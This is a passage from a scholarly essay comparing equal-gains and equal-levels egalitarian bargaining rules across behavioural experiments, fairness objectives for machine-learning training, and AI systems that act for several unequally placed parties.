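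The estimates in the lower row don't establish that people turn to equal gains once an equal split would cost someone money, though Anbarci and Feltovich expected this. The worst-off-first rule predicts a response of 0 when both baselines are below half and 1 when one is above half, because the better-placed person then gets exactly her baseline. The rise from 0.68 to 0.87 could therefore come from a mixture of pairs, some equalizing gains and others giving priority to whoever has less. In the lower row, the two rules differ in how much the better-placed person gains over her baseline. From baselines of £2 and £6, Finn gains £1 under equal gains and nothing under worst-off first. A self-interested Finn would hold out for some gain, so equal gains is the more plausible explanation of many of these agreements.

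### When people have earned their position

People sometimes agree to an equal split that leaves them below their baseline. In an experiment that Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer published in 1982, chance gave one person in each pair the better baseline, worth about 80 percent of the total. Anbarci and Feltovich note that a substantial number of pairs still divided the money equally. In those pairs, the person with the better baseline did what Ben would do if he accepted (10, 10). This is some of the best evidence that people will put equal shares ahead of voluntary participation. But the subjects bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of their agreement, so some may have wanted to avoid looking greedy.

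Hoffman and Spitzer (1985) tested whether earning the better position changes this. Some subjects got it by chance and others by winning a game of skill, and only some were told in the instructions that using it was legitimate. Winning the game had only a minor effect by itself, and the instructions mattered more. Subjects exploited their position more when they had won it and been told that using it was legitimate, but even then they received less on average than their baselines.

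The Aberdeen subjects also earned their baselines. They spent five minutes turning letters into numbers from a key and received 15p for each completed word. One person in each pair got shorter words, though nobody was told this, so luck still affected what they appeared to have earned. Their response to the baselines was not clearly stronger than in the 2013 experiment, where baselines were assigned by chance. A later experiment by Feltovich compared earned and assigned baselines directly and found a small but significant increase in the response when people had earned them.

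What counts as earning may matter too. Schurter and Wilson had one person decide alone how to share a sum with another. Deciders gave away less when they were selected by a quiz than by a die roll, and least when they were selected for having completed or attempted more university courses.

Alexander Cappelen and colleagues separated choice from luck in a 2007 experiment with Norwegian students. Each student chose how much money to invest, and chance set the rate of return. Pairs then combined what they had produced, and each student proposed a division. Cappelen and colleagues estimated that about 44 percent of the students considered an equal division fair, 38 percent wanted to divide the money in proportion to what people had invested, and 18 percent thought everyone should keep what they had produced. Someone who applied the second group's rule to Ben would let him keep the part of his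 lead that comes from longer hours but not the part from better soil.

Nobody could refuse a proposal, so bargaining power can't explain the results. But the students had their own money at stake, so Cappelen and colleagues had to estimate how far each student had departed from what they thought fair. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden avoided this complication in 2020 by asking people in the United States and Norway to divide earnings between two other people. Participants in both countries accepted more inequality when it reflected performance than when it came from luck, and Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians. In both countries, the source of the inequality mattered much more than the cost of redistribution.

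### Needs and tastes

Researchers can use surveys to ask about welfare without any bargaining. In 1984 Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel reported how applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem would divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith, who want them only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of the vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado.

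Eighty-two percent chose to give Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith everything else, which provides each with 800 milligrams. Yaari and Bar-Hillel then asked other applicants about the same fruit and numbers, but the numbers now described how much each man would pay, given his tastes. Only 28 percent of these applicants chose the same division. The most popular answer, at 35 percent, gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados. That division has the largest total value but leaves Jones with twice as much as Smith, and hardly anyone chose it when the question was about vitamins.

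Most respondents therefore treated the two cases differently, just as a defender of Rawls would treat Dev's disability differently from his expensive meals. But few of them followed Rawls completely, since only 9 percent gave both men equal amounts of each fruit in the version about tastes.

Another version comes closer to testing the two egalitarian rules. Smith now gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit, so an equal split of the fruit gives Jones 600 milligrams and Smith 240. Equal gains over that split would give Jones 7 grapefruit, for totals of 700 and 340. Equalizing the vitamin would give Jones only 4 grapefruit and leave each man with 400 milligrams. About four fifths of respondents again chose equality, although it puts Jones 200 milligrams below his total under the equal split.

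This is fairly strong evidence that people favour equal levels when basic needs are at stake and neither person has done anything to acquire a lead. It is weaker evidence about Ben's case, because the questions didn't give Jones a prior claim to any fruit and an equal split was only one of the available answers. Respondents also risked nothing of their own, so the survey shows what they thought right for others rather than what they would accept for themselves.

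### Giving up equality

The bargaining experiment by Galeotti and colleagues tests whether people give absolute priority to whoever gets less, as both egalitarian rules do when the baselines are zero. At the University of East Anglia, 112 people bargained in pairs over two or three possible divisions of points, with 20 points worth £1. Each pair had two minutes to exchange messages and agree, and received nothing if they did not agree. Each person faced 22 situations, with changing partners. In the situations below, every pair could choose 40 points for one person and 120 for the other, or an equal division whose size varied.

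| Equal division | Chose equal division | Chose (40, 120) | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 80) | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| (70, 70) | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| (60, 60) | 64% | 30% | 5% |
| (50, 50) | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| (40, 40) | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| (30, 30) | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Maximin selects equality in the first four rows, whether we apply it to gains or levels. But when equality offered 50 points each, most pairs preferred an agreement in which one person gave up 10 points so that the other could gain 70. When equality offered 70 points each, only 9 percent chose (40, 120), even though its total is higher, so pairs weren't simply maximizing the total either. In the last two rows, where equality would only waste money, hardly anyone wanted it.

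Some people may have accepted 40 points hoping to be the better-off person in another round. Galeotti and colleagues doubt that a general rule like this explains the results, because the share choosing equality differed so much between situations. Still, the unequal agreements are weaker evidence about a single decision that fixes two people's positions for life.

When pairs could also choose the mirror image, (120, 40), many improvised a game of rock-paper-scissors to decide who would get the 120. The winner then almost always got it, although the result wasn't binding. If both have an equal chance of winning, each gets 80 points on average, more than a guaranteed 50. Pairs hardly ever did this when only one unequal division was available, since only one of them would have had a chance at the larger amount.

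Adding the mirror image of the unequal option also made equality more popular in some cases. When the options were (50, 50) and (40, 120), 32 percent agreed on equality. When (120, 40) was added, 46 percent did, and the equal division now looked like a compromise between two extremes. Over all the situations, 40 percent chose equality when there were two unequal options and 35 percent when there was one. This pattern violates Nash's condition of contraction independence, which the equal-gains rule also satisfies.

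Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer found a similar willingness to trade equality for a higher total among people who did not know what position they would have. From the 1980s they had groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland choose a principle for distributing income before chance assigned each student to an income class. Nearly four fifths of about 80 groups chose to maximize average income subject to a minimum that the group set. Almost none chose maximin, the principle Rawls expected people to choose in his original position. The choice of a minimum suggests that the students cared about how badly the poorest could do, but not that they gave the poorest absolute priority.

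A single session with small payments only loosely resembles the choice Rawls describes, in which the parties settle the terms of their whole lives. The experiment also can't test the equal-gains rule, because the students had no unequal baselines to protect when they chose.

### How a rule could become customary

People may learn to expect equal gains even if nobody thinks they are especially just. Peter Vanderschraaf modelled this in *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (2018). His agents bargain repeatedly, estimate from experience how likely others are to make each claim, and then make the claim with the highest expected payoff. They can come to treat either equal shares or equal gains as the natural agreement, and when the two differ, they tend to settle on equal gains.

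Eva and Finn's baselines of £1 and £4 show how this can happen. Suppose each asks only for an amount that one of the two rules would give them, so Eva asks for £3.50 or £5 and Finn asks for £5 or £6.50. If they ask for more than £10 in total, both get only their baselines. Eva expects to do better by asking for £5 only if she thinks the chance that Finn will also ask for £5 is above 62.5 percent. Finn expects to do better by asking for £6.50 if he thinks the chance that Eva will ask for £3.50 is above 40 percent. If both begin by thinking the other's two claims are equally likely, Eva asks for £3.50 and Finn for £6.50. They reach an agreement and expect the same claims next time, so this division soon becomes a custom.

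Finn can be bolder because he loses less if they fail to agree. The custom therefore comes from the same advantage that troubled Sen in the case of the unemployed worker. The custom also appears more slowly among real people. With single demands and both baselines below half, the Aberdeen subjects responded only a quarter as much as equal gains require. Their response tended to be stronger in the fifth round of bargaining than in the first, but the difference was at most weakly significant, and five rounds leave little time to learn.

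Bruner (2018), in *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms*, models a population whose members each apply one of four general rules to a range of problems: equal gains, Nash's product, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or the largest total. If two people's rules prescribe different divisions, both get only their baselines. A newcomer with an unusual rule does no better than the majority, and usually worse, so any of the four can persist once it is common enough. Which one spreads depends largely on how many people follow it at the start.

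Bruner next lets people whose rules conflict narrow the options in a way that reflects what they both accept, then apply their rules again. Under this procedure, the rule that maximizes the total has stability properties that the others lack, though he treats this result as tentative. His model can't show that equal gains would displace equal levels, because it leaves out the equal-levels rule and measures resources rather than welfare. Together with Vanderschraaf's model, it suggests that which custom wins depends heavily on what people do when they disagree.

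Custom can also shape opinions about fairness. In another experiment, published in 1993, Binmore and colleagues had subjects practise against computers that steered them towards the outcome that one of several rules would give, including equal gains and the largest total. The subjects then bargained with one another. When asked afterwards what would be fair, they tended to name something close to the outcome their own group had settled into. So nearly everyone within a group could agree about what was fair, even though groups with different histories disagreed.

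## Gains and levels as training objectives, 2015 to 2026

The choice between gains and levels also arises when one statistical model makes predictions about several groups of people. A bank might use a single formula to predict applicants' incomes from their ages. If income rises quickly with age in one group and slowly in another, a formula that fits the first group will be less accurate for the second. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over everyone in the data, which is a utilitarian rule if we treat accuracy as welfare.

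Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, treat the groups as bargainers. A group's welfare is its average error with a minus sign, so smaller errors are better. Its baseline is its error under a simple default, such as predicting the overall average for everyone. Three existing training objectives then correspond to bargaining rules:

- *Minimize the worst group's error.* This is maximin over levels. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues developed a version for neural networks in 2019.
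- *Maximize the smallest improvement over the baseline.* This is the equal-gains rule. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed it for linear models in 2015.
- *Minimize the largest regret.* A group's regret is the difference between its error and the lowest error that any available model could give it. This is the *equal-loss* rule, which Youngsub Chun studied in 1988 and which Alekh Agarwal and Tong Zhang applied to training in 2022.

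The equal-loss rule measures how far people fall short of their best possible results, so it doesn't need a baseline. Mill's equal-loss tax, by contrast, measures losses from what people had before the tax. Han and colleagues propose a fourth objective, which maximizes the smallest *share* of possible improvement that any group receives.

The rules are easy to confuse. In their February 2026 preprint, Han and colleagues imagine one group that could improve by 100 points and another that could improve by 20. Reducing each group's error by 10 points would capture 10 percent of the first group's possible improvement and 50 percent of the second's, but they give the figures as 90 and 50 percent. Those figures come from leaving each group 10 points short of its full possible improvement, which is the equal-loss rule.

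### One slope for two groups

A second example from the paper is simple enough to work out under all four objectives. The model predicts an outcome from one feature, and has to use the same slope $\theta$ for both groups. The best slope is 2 for the first group and 7 for the second. Their average squared errors are

$$R_1 = (\theta - 2)^2 + 1, \qquad R_2 = (\theta - 7)^2 + 9$$

The 1 and the 9 come from noise, which no slope can remove. The baseline is a slope of 0, which gives errors of 5 and 58, so the groups' errors can fall by at most 4 and 49. Han and colleagues report the shares in the last two rows of this table, and the same formulas give the rest.

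| Objective | Slope | Errors | Shares of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group's error | 5.3 | 11.9 and 11.9 | −172% and 94% |
| Smallest improvement | 2 | 1 and 34 | 100% and 49% |
| Largest regret | 4.5 | 7.25 and 15.25 | −56% and 87% |
| Smallest share | 3.1 | 2.2 and 24.1 | 69% and 69% |

The level rule more than doubles the first group's error, from 5 to 11.9, because the second group's error starts much higher. If we also require voluntary participation, the slope can't exceed 4, which gives errors of 5 and 18. The better-off side then gains nothing, as with (8, 12) for Ana and Ben.

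The gain rule chooses the first group's ideal slope because that group has the smaller gain, and the rule makes the smaller gain as large as possible. The second group still gains six times as much. Exactly equal gains would require a slope of 0, which means not using the feature.

Minimizing the largest regret leaves the first group worse off than the baseline. Ordinary training would too if the groups were the same size, since it would also choose a slope of 4.5. Han and colleagues prove that their objective can't leave any group worse off than the baseline if the baseline is one of the available models, because choosing it would already give every group a share of 0. The same is true of the gain rule, for the same reason, so this is no reason to prefer shares to gains.

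Noise affects only the level rule. The other three objectives subtract it, so they are translation invariant, like the equal-gains rule in Kalai's theorem. If the second group's noise rose from 9 to 40, the level rule would choose a slope of 7 and leave the first group with an error of 26, although no slope can reduce the noise. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) warns that the noisiest group can dominate this objective.

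More complicated models have no such formula, so training proceeds in small steps. At each step the program adjusts the model, then gives more weight to whichever group is doing worst. Depending on the objective, that is the group with the largest error, the smallest improvement, the largest regret or the smallest share.

*Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* uses Nash's rule to settle conflicts between the adjustments that different groups need. A second stage of training then optimizes for a chosen fairness goal, so the paper uses Nash's rule more to reach efficient models than to set a standard of fairness.

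People also use these objectives for reasons unrelated to fairness. Freni and colleagues want models that remain accurate when conditions change. If future data are a mixture of the groups in the training data, a model's error on the future data can't exceed its highest error on any one group. The groups may be time periods or experimental conditions, which have no interests to treat fairly.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

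The objective that Han and colleagues propose is the solution Kalai and Smorodinsky published in 1975. For two people it is the best feasible outcome in which

$$\frac{u_1 - d_1}{m_1 - d_1} = \frac{u_2 - d_2}{m_2 - d_2}$$

where $m_i$, as in Gauthier's formula, is the best result person $i$ could claim. On a graph, we draw a line from the baseline point towards the point where both people would have their best results, and stop at the edge of the feasible set.

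In the earlier case, Eva could gain up to 10 units and Finn up to 2, and each unit for Finn took 5 from Eva. Equal gains gave each of them about 1.67, and this solution gave Eva 5 and Finn 1. Equal loss gives Eva about 8.33 and Finn 0.33, leaving each about 1.67 short of their maximum. Equal gains therefore favour the person with less to gain, and equal loss does the opposite.

Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that their solution is the only one for two people that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and *individual monotonicity*, which protects a person from new options only if the other person's best result stays the same. The proof has three steps:

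1. Rescale both people's welfare so that their baselines are 0 and their best results are 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is then some point $(r, r)$.
2. Consider a smaller feasible set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and $(r, r)$. It looks the same from both sides, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require $(r, r)$.
3. Bring back the other outcomes. Neither person's best result changes, so neither may lose. Neither can gain unless the other loses, so the rule must still choose $(r, r)$.

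Alvin Roth showed in 1979 that no rule meets all four conditions for three or more people. In 1983, Haruo Imai found a leximin version that meets modified conditions, and Han and colleagues use it for larger numbers of groups.

They also say that individual monotonicity ensures that richer models never harm a group, but the condition is too weak to ensure this. Suppose the second group's noise is 58 instead of 9, which doesn't change the shares, and the bank then finds a second feature that explains 49 of it. The new feature is unrelated to the existing one and doesn't help predict the first group. The second group's possible improvement doubles to 98, and equalizing shares now gives each group 48 percent, so the first group's share falls from 69 percent.

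The gain rule satisfies strong monotonicity, so it would have let the first group keep its full improvement of 4. In their comparison of axioms, Han and colleagues list strong monotonicity as a condition that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates.

### Predicting incomes in fifty states

To see how often groups differ in their possible improvement, Han and colleagues used 2018 data from the American Community Survey on people who worked full-time all year. They predicted the logarithm of income from one feature at a time: age, education, marital status, or whether the person was the household's reference person. They did this in each of the 50 states, dividing workers once by sex and once by race (white or non-white), which gives 400 configurations.

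In 104 of the 400 configurations, one group could improve more than twice as much as the other, and the differences were larger by race than by sex. The ratio of men's possible improvement to women's, or of white workers' to non-white workers', ranged from 0.04 to 3.48. With marital status as the feature, men's possible improvement was 1.62 times women's in the median state. With reference-person status as the feature, white workers' possible improvement was 0.30 times that of non-white workers.

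In North Dakota, non-white workers could gain about ten times as much from a model based on age as white workers could. Minimizing the largest regret gives non-white workers 82 percent of their possible improvement but leaves white workers worse off than the baseline, by 74 percent of their possible improvement. Equalizing the shares gives each group 57 percent of its possible improvement.

Han and colleagues plot the results of the level and gain rules for this case but don't give percentages. The ratio is still enough to work out which group the gain rule would favor. If white workers could improve by 1 unit and non-white workers by 10, then at 57 percent each they gain 0.57 and 5.7 units. The gain rule would raise the smaller gain until white workers had their whole improvement or non-white workers had no more than a tenth of theirs. Which group the level rule would favor depends on which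 has the larger error, and that can't be worked out from the ratio.

These results show that the choice of objective can matter a great deal. They do not show that equal shares are fairer, because a rule that equalizes shares will always look best when we compare shares. The regret rule reduces the two groups' total error by about 7.5 units, compared with about 6.3 for the share rule.

The example is also extreme because the model uses only age. With all four features, the ratio by race in North Dakota rises from 0.10 to 0.32, and in California both ratios are close to 1. If the model could also use a separate slope for each group, it could give every group its best predictions at once, and all four objectives would lead to the same model. Lenders often can't do this, because the law forbids them to treat applicants differently by race or sex.

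### Accuracy and welfare

Predictions can be equally accurate for two groups and still leave one group worse off. Suppose one model underestimates everyone's income in the first group by a tenth, and another overestimates everyone's income in the second by about as much. The errors are the same size, but applicants are more likely to get loans under the second model. Some of them will benefit, and others will borrow more than they can repay. To tell which group is worse off, we need to know how the bank uses the predictions, and a model that predicts people's incomes needn't take account of what they want.

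### A baseline nobody can fall back on

In a negotiation, the baseline is what people have if they leave without an agreement. White workers in North Dakota can't withdraw from a prediction model, and if they could, the bank probably wouldn't respond by predicting the same income for everyone. Han and colleagues say that convention in the field usually determines the baseline, and they recommend one that is easy to interpret. Such a baseline makes the results easier to understand, but that doesn't entitle any group to it.

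Protecting one group's baseline can still severely limit another group's improvement. If the first group's ideal slope in the earlier example were 0.1 instead of 2, any slope above 0.2 would leave that group below its baseline. Voluntary participation would then limit the second group to about 6 percent of its possible improvement. Ben could justify his baseline by saying that he would have had 12 units without Ana, but the protected group here has no comparable reason to insist on a slope near 0.

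The overall average also fits some groups better than others. Suppose nine tenths of a state's workers belong to one group, and the two groups' average incomes differ by 10 units. The overall average is then 1 unit from the majority's average and 9 from the minority's, which adds 1 to the majority's squared error and 81 to the minority's. A model fitted to either group would remove that group's added error, so the minority can improve more just because it is smaller. Some of the difference in North Dakota may come from group size rather than age.

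Han and colleagues advise against using an existing compromise between the groups as the baseline, partly because a group satisfied with it would have no incentive to bargain. In the two-group example, ordinary training produces such a compromise at a slope of 4.5. Any change from that slope hurts one of the groups, so if participation were voluntary, the slope would stay at 4.5. Their advice avoids that outcome, but real bargainers are often satisfied with the status quo, and bargaining theory normally protects them. Before applying the rule, someone has to judge whether it is fair to set their position aside, as with Ben's fence.

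### Groups that are hard to predict

Little improvement may be possible for a group because its members' incomes depend largely on chance, or because nobody has collected the right data about them. Han and colleagues cite a US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimate that 45 million Americans have no credit record or one too thin to score.

Suppose a lender can improve its predictions by up to 100 points for people with full credit records and by up to 20 for people with thin ones. If each group gets 60 percent of its possible improvement, the groups gain 60 and 12 points, and the share rule counts them as equally well served. But if adding data on rent payments would raise the second group's possible improvement to 100 points, its 12 points are only 12 percent of what better data would allow. Applying the share rule to the current data hides this shortfall, much as equalizing welfare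 can hide the poverty of people who have learned to expect little.

The level rule would at least draw attention to the second group's large errors. But training with it might make predictions worse for everyone else to reduce those errors, when the better remedy is to collect the missing data.

Poor data also make the share rule harder to apply, because someone has to estimate the best possible model for each group. In the guarantee that Han and colleagues prove, the possible error in the smallest share is proportional to

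$$\frac{1}{\Delta\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest possible improvement of any group and $n$ is the size of the smallest sample. If $\Delta$ is ten times smaller, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as much data.

### Choosing by axioms

Han and colleagues regard the axioms as a guide to the choice of objective but don't claim that the axioms settle it. In a summary for non-specialists on the conference's page for *Maximin Relative Improvement*, they call their framework a "decision guide" for people who first identify which principles matter in their setting.

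Scale invariance is the condition that most clearly separates their rule from the other three. It is very useful when comparing language models across different benchmarks, as they suggest doing, because a point on one test may have nothing in common with a point on another. But in the income data, all errors are already in the same units, so the condition discards a comparison that the bank could make. If a unit of error does about the same harm in both groups, the bank has good reason to count an improvement of 10 units as larger than an improvement of 1.

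## Which rule for an AI that acts for unequally placed people?

An AI system that acts for several people has to choose among policies that favour different people, whereas a lender's model only predicts incomes. Suppose the valley where Ana and Ben farm is about to get a system that allocates water, machinery and delivery slots. The system's best policies would produce 20 units of welfare to divide between the two farmers. Without the system, Ana would again have 2 and Ben 12.

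*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) raises the same problem for a couple who buy a domestic robot and for two nations that might share a very powerful AI. Critch wants the system's policy to be Pareto optimal but points out that this isn't enough, since a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal.

Engineers often combine several people's interests by giving each person's welfare a weight and maximizing the weighted sum. If Ana and Ben have equal weights, every full division of the 20 units is equally good. If one person's weight is even slightly higher, that person gets everything. Requiring voluntary participation changes these extremes to (8, 12) and (2, 18), but no weights single out (5, 15). Critch suggests altering the welfare functions slightly so that the edge of the feasible set curves and the system can aim at a particular point,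 though the designers still have to choose that point.

### Baselines for an AI system

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes the disagreement point as a fallback that "a designer must specify and usually leaves implicit". It can be implicit in what a score of 0 means. Suppose a developer programs the valley's system to maximize the lowest score that anyone receives. The same code applies the equal-gains rule if 0 means that a person is exactly as well off as without the system, but applies maximin to levels if 0 stands for the same level of welfare for everyone.

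At least four baselines are plausible for the valley:

- *No system*: the farmers carry on as before.
- *Present policy*: an older system, with settings that suit large farms, keeps running.
- *Separate systems*: Ben buys a system of his own, and Ana can't afford one.
- *Rivalry*: Ana borrows to buy one too, and the two systems bid against each other for water and machinery, which leaves both farmers worse off.

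| Baseline | Ana and Ben at the baseline | Equal gains | Maximin with voluntary participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | (2, 12) | (5, 15) | (8, 12) |
| Present policy | (3, 15) | (4, 16) | (5, 15) |
| Separate systems | (2, 16) | (3, 17) | (4, 16) |
| Rivalry | (1, 9) | (6, 14) | (10, 10) |

The first baseline favours whoever did well under the old arrangements, regardless of how. The present policy favours whoever its designers favoured, perhaps by accident. Like the default predictor that Han and colleagues use as a disagreement point, it is easy for designers to calculate, but nobody has a special claim to it. The baseline of separate systems favours people with money, data and technical staff, and it changes with the technology. If private systems become cheap, Ana's baseline rises, but if they become more powerful and stay expensive, only Ben's does.

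Maximin with voluntary participation gives Ana more than equal gains does in every row, but it also makes her result depend more on the choice of baseline. Her result ranges from 4 to 10 under that rule and from 3 to 6 under equal gains.

Peitler and Schlag avoid the choice, because their relative scales run from each person's worst option to the best and need no disagreement point. But if only the available options set the scale, their rule can give less weight to a person's interests merely because a capable AI could harm that person. If each farmer could end up with anything from 0 to 20, a unit counts equally for both. Now suppose the system could also ruin Ana and leave her at −20, though nobody intends to use that option. Her scale becomes twice as long, so each unit for her counts half as much, and the rule gives all 20 units to Ben.

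### The case for equal gains

A shared system needs the consent of whoever could prevent it or build another. Critch argues that unless joint ownership attracts each party, the parties will get separate machines, and the question of whose values a shared system ought to serve will be moot. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, describe how this could happen between nations. Two governments that can't agree on a policy for a joint system may race to build their own, which leaves each less time to make its system safe. That could harm people in both countries, so an egalitarian who cares mainly about the worse-off country also has a reason to want the stronger one to join.

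Like most arguments from participation, the argument supports a floor under Ben's welfare but doesn't tell us how to divide what lies above it. Critch treats each party's best alternative to an agreement as a minimum that the policy must reach, and warns that people may exaggerate their alternatives. Exaggeration, like a real improvement to his baseline, benefits Ben half as much under equal gains as under maximin with voluntary participation.

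A better argument for equal gains is that equalizing welfare would require an assistant to know and do more than it should. A couple's domestic robot can find out how much each of them wants the kitchen cleaned or the car charged. To equalize their welfare, it would have to learn about their health, careers and friendships, and then do more of the chores that matter to whichever has the worse life. Most couples would find this intrusive and beyond the robot's job. The argument also applies to software that schedules meetings for a team, but it is weaker for a system that controls most of the water in a valley.

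People also say that equal gains harm no one, but that depends on the baseline. At (8, 12) Ben is as well off as he was before anyone had an AI system, but 4 units worse off than he would be with a private one. If he is entitled only to the first comparison, he has no complaint.

Even with an agreed baseline, the parties may disagree about what they will gain. Critch and Russell give an example in which Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30, and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27 by their own beliefs, and so prefers this to an even split.

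John Harsanyi proved that when people have the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their welfare. Critch and Russell prove that when beliefs differ, the weights must change over time, in proportion to how well each person's beliefs predicted what the system has observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thinks a red cake is nine times as likely as Bob does. If the cake is red, her weight becomes nine times his, so she gets all of it. Any policy with fixed weights is worse for at least one of them, by that person's own estimate.

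Equalizing expected gains in this way can produce very unequal results. One person ends with 30 and the other with nothing, though they could have had 20 each. They also can't both be right to expect 27, because on any single estimate of the chance of a red cake, their expected results add up to 30 under the bet, compared with 40 if they share.

Such bets are worse when people start unequal. If Ben can pay for better rainfall forecasts, the valley's system will shift its priorities towards him season after season. The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have chosen not to revise them. If Ana realizes that Ben's forecasts are better, she will want to use them, and Critch suggests that a party in her position might give up some control over the system in exchange for them, so Ben would gain control in that case too.

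### The case for equal levels

Ben is ahead under all four baselines. If his lead comes partly from fencing off the well, a system that equalizes gains will preserve that part of his lead every season, while a system that equalizes levels will not preserve it.

The appeal to consent also overlooks people like Iris, whose consent nobody needs. A labourer who lives downstream in the valley owns no land and signs no contract, so the system can start without her consent.

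Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, object on similar grounds to two popular views, that AI should be aligned with the user's intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither view gives a system enough guidance when it affects many parties, and that the usual justification for both is of the wrong kind. They would align AI with principles that result from fair processes, so that its conduct can be publicly justified. If the valley's system simply followed Ben's intentions, that would not justify its policy to Ana or the labourer.

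In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) held that the main task in AI alignment is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than the true ones. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) develops this idea by applying it to the competing claims of users and society, and allows the principles to vary somewhat with local customs and the practice in question.

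A fair process could still choose either egalitarian rule. The choice depends largely on whether the participants deliberate or bargain. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin discuss resource-rational contractualism, the proposal that an AI use mental shortcuts to approximate the agreement that the affected people would reach. They favour a version centred on impartial deliberation. This matters for Ana and Ben because an AI that accurately predicted a bargain between them would reproduce Ben's advantage.

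For some AI systems, there is a more direct argument for considering levels of welfare. Gabriel argues, in an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI in certain contexts and require particular attention to how it affects the worst-off. This follows naturally from Rawls's view if the AI helps run a society's main institutions, for example by assessing benefit claims. But *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that theorists disagree about which institutions Rawls's principles cover. Some include only institutions with legal powers of coercion, which excludes private companies, while others go by how deeply an institution affects people's lives. On the second view, the principles could cover a company whose assistant most people rely on for work and credit. They probably wouldn't cover a private scheduling tool on either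 view.

### Choosing a principle behind a veil of ignorance

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested one possible fair process. They ran five online studies with 2,508 participants, of whom 2,101 remained after exclusions. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees from fields of very different density, and earned a bonus for each tree. The other three members were computer bots, though most participants thought they were people. An AI assistant would add to some of the harvests, and the participant chose one of two principles for it:

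- Help the players who are most disadvantaged at the start of the round.
- Collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the dense fields.

Some participants knew their own field when they chose. The others chose behind a "veil of ignorance" and learned their field afterwards. The last column of the table shows how many times higher the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were behind the veil.

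| Study | Participants recruited | What was distinctive | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the task | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Same task, larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Playable game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The first estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the larger second and third studies are a better guide. In the fifth study, participants saw the same charts of who would get what but no description of the aim, and the result suggests that the wording of the principles matters.

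Weidinger and colleagues then moved participants to a new, randomly chosen field and asked what they would choose for another, hypothetical round. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged stayed with that choice when it was now against their interest, compared with 30 percent of those who had made it knowing their field. Only 29 percent of the maximizers behind the veil stayed with their choice when it was against their interest.

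References to fairness in participants' explanations predicted their choices much better than their attitudes to risk did. In the first study, fairness accounted for 51 percent of the variation and risk for 6.5 percent. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have cited fairness for a choice they had made for another reason.

These results support giving priority to the worst-off over maximizing the total. They don't favour equal levels over equal gains, because neither principle tested gave everyone the same benefit. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing "provide equal benefits to everyone" in future. The assistant only added to harvests, so helping the disadvantaged never took anything from the players in the dense fields. The principle most participants chose behind the veil is therefore closest to maximin with voluntary participation, which gives (8, 12).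 It is unclear whether they would also have chosen (10, 10).

Nobody in the group owned the assistant, either, and Weidinger and colleagues list ownership among the factors that could change people's choices. An especially useful follow-up would test whether people behind a veil still favour the worst-off when one member of the group brings a private AI, as Ben could.

### When each person has a separate AI

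Ana and Ben might instead each have an AI negotiator, built by a different company. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when such agents follow different standards of fairness. In its simplest game, two agents each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first gets 4 and the second 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. An agent that wants to maximize the total would favour B, and one that wants to help whoever gets less would favour S. An agent following Nash's rule would favour tossing a coin to decide whether both choose B or both choose S, which gives averages of 3 and 1.5.

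Stastny and colleagues trained agents in this game and three others, then compared pairs trained together with pairs trained separately. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In games with several reasonable ways to cooperate, separately trained agents with the same standard of fairness did slightly worse than pairs trained together, and those with different standards did much worse. In one game, some agents punished a partner with a different standard as if it had cheated.

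Such a disagreement can arise even between two rules that are both called "egalitarian". The main text of the paper defines egalitarian welfare as the smaller of the two players' payoffs, while an appendix defines it as the smaller of their gains over what they would get if bargaining failed. The definitions agree in the game above because failure gives both players 0. But suppose failure gave the first player 1.5. The level rule would still favour S. The players' gains would be 2.5 and 1 under B, and 0.5 and 2 under S, so the gain rule would favour B if the agents couldn't toss a coin. Two companies could therefore each train an "egalitarian" agent and find that the agents fail to cooperate.

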